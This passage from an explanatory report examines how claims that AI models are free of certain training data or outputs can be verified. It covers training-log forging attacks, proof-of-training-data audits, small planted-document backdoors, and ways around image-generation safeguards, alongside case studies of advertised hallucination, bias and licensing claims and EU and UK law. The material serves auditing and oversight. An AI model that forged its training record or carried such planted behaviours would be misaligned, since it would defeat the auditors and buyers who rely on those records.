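Since a model's behaviour doesn't prove whether it was trained on the forbidden text, an auditor might ask for a log of the training run. The developer would save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and list the data used at each step. The auditor would then repeat some of the steps from one checkpoint and see whether they produce the next. If they do, and the forbidden text isn't in the log, the developer would seem to have proved that it left the text out.

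*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a developer could forge a training log. A model trains on small batches of examples. For each batch, the training program averages the examples' gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's weights. Because the adjustment depends only on this average, a developer could replace a batch in the log with another that has nearly the same average and would produce nearly the same weights.

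A dishonest developer can therefore take a real log and replace every batch that contains the forbidden text. For each one, it draws many random batches from the permitted data and substitutes the one whose result is closest to the original batch's, leaving the checkpoints unchanged. The auditor has to allow a small error because computer chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which can change the rounding. The log passes if the forged steps fall within that tolerance.

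Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor a sequence of checkpoints can formally prove that a model was not trained on certain data, so an auditor has to examine the process that produced them. Their result also undermines definitions of unlearning based on the distance to a model retrained without the data, such as Yoon and colleagues'. If the permitted data could have produced the same weights, that distance is zero, and the developer meets the definition without changing the model.

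A developer can also use forging to defend itself against an accusation based on membership inference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a "proof of repudiation", a certificate that the developer could feasibly have obtained the same model from data without the disputed item. The certificate doesn't show that the developer actually left the item out, so it can't support a "free of" label.

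### How hard is forging in practice?

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether forged steps would pass for rounding error. They trained four small networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, repeated the recorded steps ten times, and compared the resulting errors with those from published forging methods. When the forger had to replace an entire batch, the forged step's error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that is common in large training runs, it was still about 100 times the largest rounding error.

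Replacing one example in a batch was easier, because the other examples dominate the average. In batches of 100 with bfloat16, some forgeries had errors within the range of rounding error, and others had errors about ten times as large. Results varied a lot during training. Forging worked best on examples that the model already predicted well, which by then had little effect on the weights. A text the model can still learn from is harder to replace, which suggests that unusual material would be harder to hide than one news story among thousands of similar ones.

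The auditor's tolerance is hard to set. On one graphics chip, honest repetitions of a step differed by about 10⁻⁸. When Suliman and colleagues repeated steps on a different chip from the one used in training, the difference could reach 10⁻⁶, so an auditor using the tighter limit would reject an honest developer. Baluta and colleagues argue for accepting no error, since the same software, hardware and random settings should give identical results. They also proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error. Suliman and colleagues got zero error on the original type of chip after switching off an automatic speed adjustment, but they consider it unrealistic to require this when the original hardware is no longer available.

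Existing attacks would therefore probably fail against a careful auditor of a small model. There is less evidence for large language models, since the only language model tested had about 660,000 weights. Large models use big batches and may be trained on each document only once, so a forger might need to make only one small replacement.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a fuller procedure, which they call proof of training data. It works as follows:

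1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset. It combines the hashes, adds a random number and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer changes one character in one document, it gets a different seed and an unrelated order.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints.
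4. It gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The auditor recalculates the seed and checks that the starting weights and data order match.
6. For each stretch of training, the auditor tests whether the model got better at predicting the data listed for that stretch.
7. The auditor retrains any stretches that look suspicious, and perhaps some chosen at random.

Fixing the order in advance blocks forging, since a log with replacement data would imply a different order from the one the checkpoints reflect. The sixth step works because a model briefly memorises the data it has just trained on. For GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, Choi and colleagues found that memorisation of each stretch of data was strongest at the next checkpoint. Testing only 1 per cent of the data was enough to show this. At that rate, the new tests add about 1.3 per cent to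 the computing used for training, not counting any retraining.

These tests are good at exposing invented checkpoints and listed data that the developer never used, but checking a free-of claim requires finding data left off the list. The memory test can't reveal such data, because the auditor doesn't have the hidden text to test. Retraining reveals it if the auditor repeats the right stretch of training. A large addition also moves the weights further than usual, which helps the auditor choose that stretch.

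An auditor may miss a small addition to the training data. Choi and colleagues could detect programming code when it made up 5 per cent of one stretch of training data, or roughly 25 million of about 490 million tokens. The 250 planted documents that taught a hidden behaviour in Souly and colleagues' experiments had about 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of a stretch that size. If these documents were all in one of the 18 stretches and the auditor retrained two at random, the chance of picking the right one would be 11 per cent. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted behaviours of this size.

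The procedure also requires the developer to trust the auditor with its data, code and weights, and the auditor needs suitable hardware. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody can hash the data from those attempts before training begins.

Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a server that keeps separate hashed lists of current and deleted records. It proves with every update that it trained on the declared data and did not add back anything deleted. A person whose record is on the deleted list can then check that the server hasn't used it since. *zkUnlearner* (2025) extends this kind of proof with defences against two published forging methods. Speed is the obstacle, since one recent system takes up to a second per update for a model with 10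 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a faster system that checks a random sample of the updates. A recording program runs alongside the training code. At every update, it stores short fingerprints of the data, the weights before and after, and the training program's other working values. It signs each entry, which also contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove or rewrite an entry without breaking the chain.

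The program records each update before deciding at random whether to replay it, so a developer can't cheat only on the updates that will escape a check. In the main tests, the program replayed 1 per cent of updates and compared the results with the record. To check whether a text was used in training, a verifier hashes the text's word sequences and looks for those hashes in the record.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. It almost always detected swapped, added and removed data at the levels that earlier studies had found effective for planting behaviours. They also tried to alter a finished model's weights without changing the fingerprint, and the system detected every altered model they report. With the largest model split between two processors, the system made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory.

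Those detection rates are for hidden data spread evenly through training. If a replay always exposes an altered update, the chance that the developer gets away with it is

0.99^(number of altered updates)

The chance of missing every altered update is 5 per cent if there are 300 of them, 37 per cent if there are 100, and 99 per cent if there is only one. Choi and colleagues' batches had 491,520 tokens, enough to fit all of Souly and colleagues' planted documents into a single update. One update might not be enough to teach the model the behaviour, but it would make a claim of strict absence false. An auditor can improve the chance of catching an altered update by replaying more of them, which takes more computing.

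The system also depends on the security of the recording program, which runs on the developer's machines, where the developer controls everything else, including the training code and the memory. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot imitate the program, extract its contents or modify it undetected. They describe one of its protections as "best-effort". For now, a buyer has to trust that these protections will hold, even though the developer has strong reasons to break them. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but would be slower.

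What a verifier can confirm depends on what the developer releases.

| Released by the developer | Declared training data | Absence of named test data |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, method and weights | Can confirm | Can confirm |
| Weights and test data, but not training data | Cannot confirm | Can confirm |
| Access through an interface only | Cannot confirm | Cannot confirm |

The verifier needs the weights in order to check that their fingerprint matches the end of the record. Someone who can only send prompts cannot tell whether the model that replies is the one in the record. Liu and Sharma are less clear about the middle row. They say that it covers a developer who secretly trains on test data, but that the training data must also be open to protect against a developer who falsely claims to have withheld a sample. These sound like much the same offence. A cautious buyer should treat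 exclusion in general as certified only in the fully open setting, and the open-weight certificate as covering only named test sets.

The record also starts from whatever weights the developer had. If a company fine-tunes an existing model, even a flawless record of the fine-tuning does not show what data the original model was trained on.

### What a perfect record misses

Even if a record is complete and nobody has tampered with it, the checker has to decide what counts as a copy of the text. Liu and Sharma match exact runs of tokens of a fixed length, so their method misses paraphrases, as do searches for benchmark questions. If the length is 50, changing every 50th token prevents any match, although 98 per cent of the text is the same.

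This method makes quotations easier to find. A review that quotes 200 tokens of a novel would produce matches, but Choi and colleagues' procedure, which hashes each whole document, would not reveal the quotation. Both methods miss quotations shorter than the set length.

Text written by other models is harder to check. Suppose Alembic's maker never uses a certain chemistry handbook but buys a million practice questions written by a model that was trained on it. Alembic could learn much of the handbook from the questions, even though its training record would be accurate and a search of its training data for the handbook would find nothing. To rule this out, an outsider would also need training records for the model that wrote the questions and for any model that had supplied text to that one.

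A checker can also search only for texts that someone can supply. A novelist can supply their novel, but a buyer who wants a model free of nerve-agent instructions doesn't have every document that contains them. The claim then depends on a filter and how much of that material it missed.

### Open data, marker strings and date limits

The problem is simpler if a developer can show that it trained only on a known collection, because anyone can then search that collection for the data in question. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that would collect web data and license it to AI companies for a share of their revenue. The trust would also verify that participating companies had used only its data.

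Some developers publish their training data. Outsiders can then catch mistakes, as Spiesberger and colleagues did when they found copies of test questions that Olmo 3's developers had missed. But publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used nothing else. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, also released checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, so Choi and colleagues could run their memory test on models they hadn't trained. Such a test is the best evidence outsiders can get without further help from the developer, though it could miss small undeclared additions.

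Marker strings, such as the canary strings in benchmark files, take much less effort to use. Developers use them to filter their data, but an outsider can also ask a model to complete one. If the model recites a long random string that is not in the prompt, the string was almost certainly in its training data. It may have come from a web page about the benchmark, though, rather than the test questions. Zhang and colleagues' canaries avoid this problem because they look like meaningless clutter that nobody would repeat, whereas benchmark creators publicise their strings. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on copies of the test questions that lacked it.

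A developer can also claim that a model was trained on no text written after a given year. Anyone can test this by asking the model about later events. If a model supposedly limited to text from before 1930 can name the first person on the Moon, the claim is false. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the claim is true, since a model trained on a little later text may show no noticeable knowledge from it.

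Date limits are also easy to breach by accident. A scan of a Victorian novel may include a modern introduction, and a web page first published in 2015 may have been edited recently. Fine-tuning is another likely source of later material, because the example conversations that teach a model to chat are usually recent. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that both the main training and the later stages of GPT-4 may have included data from after its official cut-off date. They add that a company may update a model without changing its published cut-off date.

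## How have the "free" labels already on AI products held up?

Companies have sold AI products as free of invented facts, serious errors, bias and unlicensed images. Researchers, journalists and regulators have examined four of these claims and found specific weaknesses in each. The fifth case is a training-data certificate that a non-profit awards to companies that apply.

### Hallucination-free legal research

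A hallucination is a statement that an AI model has made up, such as a court case that doesn't exist. Judges have reprimanded lawyers for citing such cases. In 2023 and early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, launched AI tools that they said dealt with the problem, but neither published evidence for this. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content, and one of its executives said that its method reduced them "to nearly zero".

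The method is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Alembic passed the open-book test in a similar way once it had web search.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand to show that they had not kept only those the tools got wrong. Some came from bar exams, some concerned overturned cases or disagreements between courts, and 22 contained a deliberate mistake about the law. The researchers read every answer and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations, as incomplete.

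| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the hallucination rate depends on whether it is measured per question or per complete answer. Per question, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI. But it gave a complete answer to fewer than four questions in ten, and nearly half of those answers were wrong or cited the wrong source. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, but when the two Thomson Reuters tools answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

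Whether LexisNexis broke its promise depends on what "hallucination-free" means. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, but cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck it down. The case is real and the link works, so in the narrowest sense the citation is free of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in reply to every question.

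LexisNexis later released a second version of the tool and said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The study did not measure how often the tool linked to cases that don't exist, so it neither confirms nor refutes that narrower promise. It mentions another writer's report that the tool had cited cases from 2025 before that year had begun. Thomson Reuters was also inconsistent about what counts as a hallucination. One executive seemed to mean only invented cases and laws, while another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

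The narrow definition is a poor defence for a product sold to lawyers. A lawyer can spot an invented case by searching for it, but has to read a real one to find out that the court held the opposite of what the product reported. LexisNexis also promised, in its original sentence, resources that lawyers could rely on "with confidence", and few people would take that to mean only that the links worked.

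Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so 17 per cent is not an estimate of how often Lexis+ AI goes wrong in ordinary work. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to include a false statement. The tools also changed during the study. A few counterexamples are still enough to refute a claim of 100 per cent. A perfect score would not have proved it, because by the rule of three, 202 answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

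Retrieval had not removed the errors because the tools often found the wrong documents or misinterpreted relevant ones. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's, often when the documents it had found looked relevant.

The tools were also difficult to test. LexisNexis's terms of use forbid automated access, so the researchers pasted in each question by hand. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and agreed only after the team released its first results.

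### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that the software had written a million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1 per cent, or one in 1,000. The company later advertised a rate of "<1 per 100,000", a hundred times lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it also claimed a "critical" hallucination rate of less than 0.001 per cent, which is also one in 100,000.

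The rate could have fallen because the software improved, because the company narrowed its definition of "severe" or because it changed how it counted. A hospital could not tell from the advertised figure which of these had happened.

Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries to support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Pieces had more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, but checking 300,000 of them would take a long time. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each one with the patient's record, the work would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 years full-time.

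The summaries also weren't independent. The first million covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each, and an error about a patient's allergy could easily reappear the next day. If summaries of the same patient had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 2.3, so the reviewers would need nearly 700,000 summaries.

A company could get a low rate much more easily by dividing the number of errors that clinicians report by the number of summaries produced. If clinicians reported 40 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries, the rate would be 0.7 per 100,000, which meets the claim. But if they had noticed only one error in ten, the true rate would be 7 per 100,000. This example is hypothetical and doesn't describe what Pieces did, but it shows why a hospital needs to know how a rate was measured.

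The Texas Attorney General's office investigated and concluded in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software. The office did not give its own estimate of the error rate in the announcement, so the public still doesn't know the true rate.

Pieces and the state settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the state filed with a court. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) dates the filing to late August. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that the agreement lasts five years and includes no fine. If Pieces advertises a measurement, it must clearly explain what the measurement means and how the company calculated it or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have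 an outside auditor substantiate it. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the known risks are and which misuses make errors more likely.

Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, which does not mention the safety of its products. It also said that the rate came from an independently developed system for classifying errors by severity, and that the industry has no common system for doing so.

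That last point describes the industry fairly, but it makes the missing definition a bigger problem, because when every seller classifies errors in its own way, a hospital can't interpret "severe" without seeing the seller's classification. The word "severe" is also easily dropped. The HIPAA Journal reports that Pieces claimed an "error rate" of less than one in 100,000, which would cover every wrong date and misspelt drug name.

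The settlement lets hospitals find out more, at least for a while. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* explains that Pieces could ask the state to cancel it after one year if regulation or industry standards had changed or the company had complied.

### "Zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sells face recognition software that other companies build into products such as home security systems. Between late 2018 and early 2024, its website promised "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". In its *Complaint*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that polices misleading advertising, disputes both the claim of zero bias and the claim of training with millions of faces.

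Face recognition can fail by matching two different people or by failing to match two pictures of the same person. IntelliVision submitted its software in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to NIST, which tests such systems and publishes the results. The software's error rates differed by sex and by region of birth, and it was not among the 100 best that NIST had tested at avoiding missed matches. According to the FTC, the company had no tests of its own to support the claim of zero bias.

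The company had also trained the software on about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. It then created several variants of each picture. Ten variants per person would have given it a million images without adding any new faces, so a claim about images might have been accurate even though the claim about faces was false.

IntelliVision never said what it meant by "bias" in its "zero bias" claim, and better software would not solve that problem. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the complaint but refused to endorse the view that unbiased software must have equal error rates for every group. Others might define bias by the developer's intentions, or by how carefully it had tried to avoid differences. He voted against IntelliVision because it had left customers to guess what it meant. He wrote that a seller who does this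 must be able to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

This is a sensible rule for any "free of" claim because it stops companies from benefiting from vague wording. Under such a rule, LexisNexis could not rely on the narrow meaning of "hallucination-free" if reasonable customers understood the broader one.

Even with a definition, no test could prove a claim of exactly zero difference. Suppose a system wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10,000 from one group and two in 10,000 from another. A tester who compares 100,000 pairs from each group can expect 10 errors in the first and 20 in the second. With numbers that small, a standard statistical test would find no significant difference about half the time. A seller would do better to state a margin, for example that no group's error rate is more than 1.5 times another's, and run a test large enough to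 support it.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars IntelliVision from claiming that its software is accurate, effective or free of bias unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to back the claim. The order does not set a margin, but it requires qualified people to carry out the testing objectively, using methods that experts in the field generally accept. The company must record the dates, the methods, and the number and source of the images and people. It must also keep any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results", which would make it harder to run several tests and mention only the best.

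These records go to the FTC when it asks for them. The order does not require IntelliVision to publish them, so a door lock maker that buys the software still depends on the company or the FTC for them. The order lasts 20 years and imposes no fine. IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC published the proposed order on 3 December 2024, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*. The FTC received no public comments and approved the final order 5–0.

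### Firefly and the licensed images

Adobe released Firefly, its image generator, in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024) reports that Adobe promoted it as "commercially safe" and said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. Adobe contrasted this with competitors such as Midjourney, which had learned from images scraped from across the internet. The claim had no cut-off, and "mainly" left room for other sources.

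Bloomberg found that some of the stock images used to train Adobe's Firefly had come from AI generators, including Midjourney. Adobe had never made this clear in its many presentations about Firefly's training data. The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated* puts the AI-made share at about 5 per cent of the training data, based on statements in Adobe's online discussion group.

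Contributors had submitted the images to Adobe as they would other stock pictures. They could sell AI-made images if they labelled them as AI-made, but they did not have to name the generator, according to MarketBeat's *Adobe's Firefly image generator was reportedly trained on AI images from Midjourney* (2024). Adobe therefore might not have been able to tell from its own records how many had come from Midjourney.

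Adobe deliberately included AI-generated images in Firefly's training data, though some employees had opposed this from the early stages. iMore's *The Firefly generative AI was fed Midjourney images to help it learn* quotes an Adobe employee, who wrote that the AI images improved the training data and that "we decided to include this content for the commercially released version".

Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training its 'ethical AI'* quotes Adobe's reply that every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including the "very small subset" made with AI, goes through rigorous moderation. This does not contradict the 5 per cent figure, because a small share of submissions can be a larger share of the training data. Moderators can check a picture for logos or famous characters, but they can't see what its generator was trained on. Creative Bloq reproduced a post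 in which one critic said that many of the AI images in Adobe Stock still carried the names of artists from the original prompts. Some of those artists were suing over the use of their work to train other image generators.

The claim that the images were licensed may well be true, since whoever uploaded a Midjourney picture agreed to Adobe's terms. But customers had reason to think that Firefly did not depend on scraped art, and its training data included Midjourney images. Alembic's maker would be in the same position if it bought practice questions generated by a model trained on a forbidden handbook.

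Whether this harms a customer depends on what the customer wanted. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, thought the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less commercially safe. But she thought they did undermine the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024). Adobe also offered business customers an indemnity against copyright claims, which helps a company worried about being sued but not one that chose Firefly because it objected to scraping.

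### A certificate for licensed training data

The other four claims came from sellers, but Fairly Trained, a non-profit that started in January 2024, certifies other companies' models. Its Licensed Model certificate is for any generative model that "doesn't use any copyrighted work without a license". A developer that relies on fair use, the American copyright exception that allows some copying without permission, cannot get this certificate.

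Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* sets out the rules. The cut-off is zero, because every item of training data must fall into one of four groups:

- material that someone with the necessary rights has supplied under a contract for use as training data;
- material under an open licence that suits the purpose;
- material in the public domain worldwide;
- material that the developer fully owns.

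The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer builds on and any model that generated its synthetic data. Firefly would probably fail this test because of the Midjourney images, unless Fairly Trained made an exception for synthetic images supplied through a stock library. To apply the rule properly, a developer has to know which generator made each image, and Adobe did not require its contributors to disclose this.

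Fairly Trained counts a licence from a record label or stock library as consent, even if the individual musicians and photographers were never asked. It acknowledges that creators disagree about this, and says the certificate is meant to distinguish companies that license data from those that scrape it. Such a certificate would not settle the complaint of artists who, according to Tom's Guide, felt that Adobe had coerced them into letting it use their work.

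A company can also certify one model inside a larger product. An image generator, for example, might use one network to interpret the prompt and others to draw the picture, each with different training data. Since August 2024, Fairly Trained has required companies with such a certificate to tell users which parts it covers (*Updating our individual model certification*). Few labels on AI products distinguish so explicitly between a model and the system it belongs to.

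Fairly Trained bases its certification on a written application. Its founder told Scientific American, in *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, that applicants answer a list of questions. They must have a robust process for checking the rights to their data and for recording what went into each model. Fairly Trained may ask for more information, and it reviews each certificate every year. Its published procedure does not include inspecting the training data or testing the model. Applicants pay $150 to $500 to apply and $500 to $6,000 a year after that, depending on revenue. These fees would not cover an extensive audit.

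Nine companies, most of them in music, held Fairly Trained's certificate at launch. *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* reported five more in March 2024, including KL3M, the first certified language model. Two more, the music platform Jen and the audio company Kits AI, received certificates for individual models that August.

In December 2025, Fairly Trained's list of certified companies and models had 13 names. Eleven were music businesses, one made voice software and one was KL3M. None of the companies behind the best-known chatbots was on it, and neither were Jen, Kits AI or Bria AI, an image company that had been among the first nine certified. The list doesn't include reasons for absences. A certificate may have lapsed or been withdrawn, or Fairly Trained may list individual models elsewhere, so a missing name doesn't necessarily mean a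 finding against the company.

The list shows that some developers, mainly of music models, were willing to describe their data sources to an outsider and accept a strict rule, but not how often an applicant with unlicensed data would be certified. Fairly Trained relies on companies to report changes in their practices, and can withdraw a certificate if new information emerges. But a developer that hides a scraped dataset when it applies is unlikely to report it later, and an outsider would struggle to detect it from the model. One way to measure this risk would be a positive control, in which a cooperating company submits an application with a known flaw to see whether the reviewers find it.

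### Number, definition or evidence

The five claims had different weaknesses, and some had more than one.

| Claim | Stated cut-off | Who checked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI: hallucination-free citations | Zero | University researchers | Definition |
| Pieces: severe hallucination rate | 1 in 100,000 | Texas attorney general | Evidence |
| IntelliVision: no gender or racial bias | Zero | NIST and the FTC | Number and evidence |
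| Firefly: licensed images, commercially safe | None | Journalists | Definition |
| Fairly Trained: no unlicensed work | Zero | Fairly Trained, from written answers | Limited evidence, no known false certificate |

IntelliVision's label is the clearest numerical failure, because published results for its software showed differences between groups and the company had trained it on a small fraction of the faces advertised. Thomson Reuters' "nearly zero" also fails numerically if misreading a real case counts as a hallucination. No one has shown that Pieces' true rate is above one in 100,000. The state doubted the figure, the company stands by it, and neither has published the checked summaries that would settle the question.

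The two enforcement cases suggest that regulators don't need to measure the true rate themselves, because they can ask the seller for the tests behind its claim. A seller with no tests can't defend the claim, even if its product is good. Neither case ended in a fine. The companies only had to explain or substantiate future claims, so a company tempted to publish an impressive number risked little beyond publicity and paperwork. IntelliVision's false claim about bias was on its website for about five years, and for most of that time NIST's public results already contradicted it.

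## What does the law accept as proof that content or data is absent?

Hardly any AI law sets a number below which content or data counts as absent. Most use a word such as "adequate" or "insignificant" and leave regulators and courts to interpret it. The laws also differ in who has the burden of proof. This matters because tests of AI systems are often inconclusive, and an inconclusive test counts against whoever has that burden.

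| Legal question | Standard | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system generate forbidden images? (EU) | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards | The regulator, though the provider needs evidence that its safeguards work |
| Does the model contain personal data? (EU) | "Insignificant" likelihood of obtaining any | The developer |
| Does the model contain copies of works? (Germany and the UK) | A copy in the weights | The copyright owner |
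| Which sources must a developer list? (EU) | Top 10 per cent of scraped domains, and public datasets above 3 per cent | Nobody has to prove that other sources are absent |

### The European image ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban two kinds of system from 2 December 2026. The first makes or alters realistic pictures, video, sound or similar material that shows an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or shows such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second makes or alters child sexual abuse material.

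A provider, meaning a company that puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- making such material is "the intended purpose of the AI system";
- the system's design, training or capabilities make it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no "significant technical modification" to reach, and the provider has not built in "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse.

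The ban therefore depends on purpose, or on ability combined with missing safeguards. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, states that "Capability alone does not engage the prohibition". An organisation that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the forbidden material.

A provider can therefore comply with the ban even if its model can draw forbidden images, as long as the system around the model blocks them. In the terms used for Alembic, the ban requires something close to an output claim, but no capability claim. The preamble to the regulation states that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

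The law is less clear about how well the safeguards have to work. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a filter lowers the rate from 1 in 10 requests to 1 in 1,000, someone who scripts 3,000 requests still has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one image. Whether that makes the image a "reproducible" outcome depends on how many attempts a regulator allows, which the ban does not specify.

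The preamble lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters on outputs and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. Data cleaning alone looks like a weak safeguard against child abuse imagery, because Creţu and colleagues found that filtering out pictures of children gave little protection.

The ban is also hard to apply to models that anyone can download. Providers must allow for users who get around the safeguards, but only if they can do so without "significant technical modification", which the ban does not define. A cleverly worded prompt presumably doesn't count. Fine-tuning a model on sexual images might count because it changes the model's weights, but it may take an ordinary user only an afternoon with free software. The developer of a downloadable model therefore can't yet be sure whether it must allow for such fine-tuning.

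The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Given fines of that size, William Fry advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible, and evidence of their safeguards and tests. The firm doubts that a provider could show adequate safeguards with its terms of use alone.

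The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version of it during negotiations.

### When the test is a crime

By the rule of three, a provider that wants to show that its model produces forbidden images in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000 attempts that produce none. For child sexual abuse material, any attempt that succeeds may make the tester a criminal. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* (Today's Family Lawyer) explains that in Britain, criminal liability for creating or possessing such images has stopped developers from running these tests. A positive control would be an even greater legal problem, because it would need a model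 known to produce abuse images.

Testers can use a legal stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with pictures of children wearing glasses, but someone must then show that it behaves like the illegal material it replaces. For intimate images of adults, a company could test its filters on photographs of consenting volunteers.

The EU's ban on systems that generate child abuse material has an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people with a legitimate reason for handling such material. According to the preamble, legitimate reasons include red-teaming and evaluation. Because the defence depends on national law, a tester who is protected in one member state might not be in another.

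In November 2025 the UK government announced that it would authorise technology companies and child safety charities to check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Hanson (2025) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government's amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government argues in a policy paper that without such tests developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

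The amendments let a minister make regulations that give authorised people a defence to the relevant offences, so a tester needs both the regulations and an authorisation before starting. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Tang (2026), in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders*, gives 29 June as the date the Act would take effect. But on 25 August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked its section on child abuse image-generators in England and Wales as "Prospective", meaning not yet in force, so a developer would need to check the status of each provision before relying on it.

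If only authorised people can test a model under the British scheme, an independent researcher who doubts a result can't legally repeat the test. Buyers and parents will have to trust the authorised testers, so it would help if the regulations required those testers to publish how many attempts they made and which methods they used.

### Personal data and the "insignificant" chance

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. If a model counts as anonymous, people cannot use the GDPR to have their details in it corrected or deleted, so a developer benefits from being able to call the model "free of personal data".

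The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, set the conditions for that label in Opinion 28/2024. Regulators must judge each model individually, and the EDPB (2024) does not accept that training always turns personal data into something anonymous. Two likelihoods must both be "insignificant":

- that someone can extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical methods;
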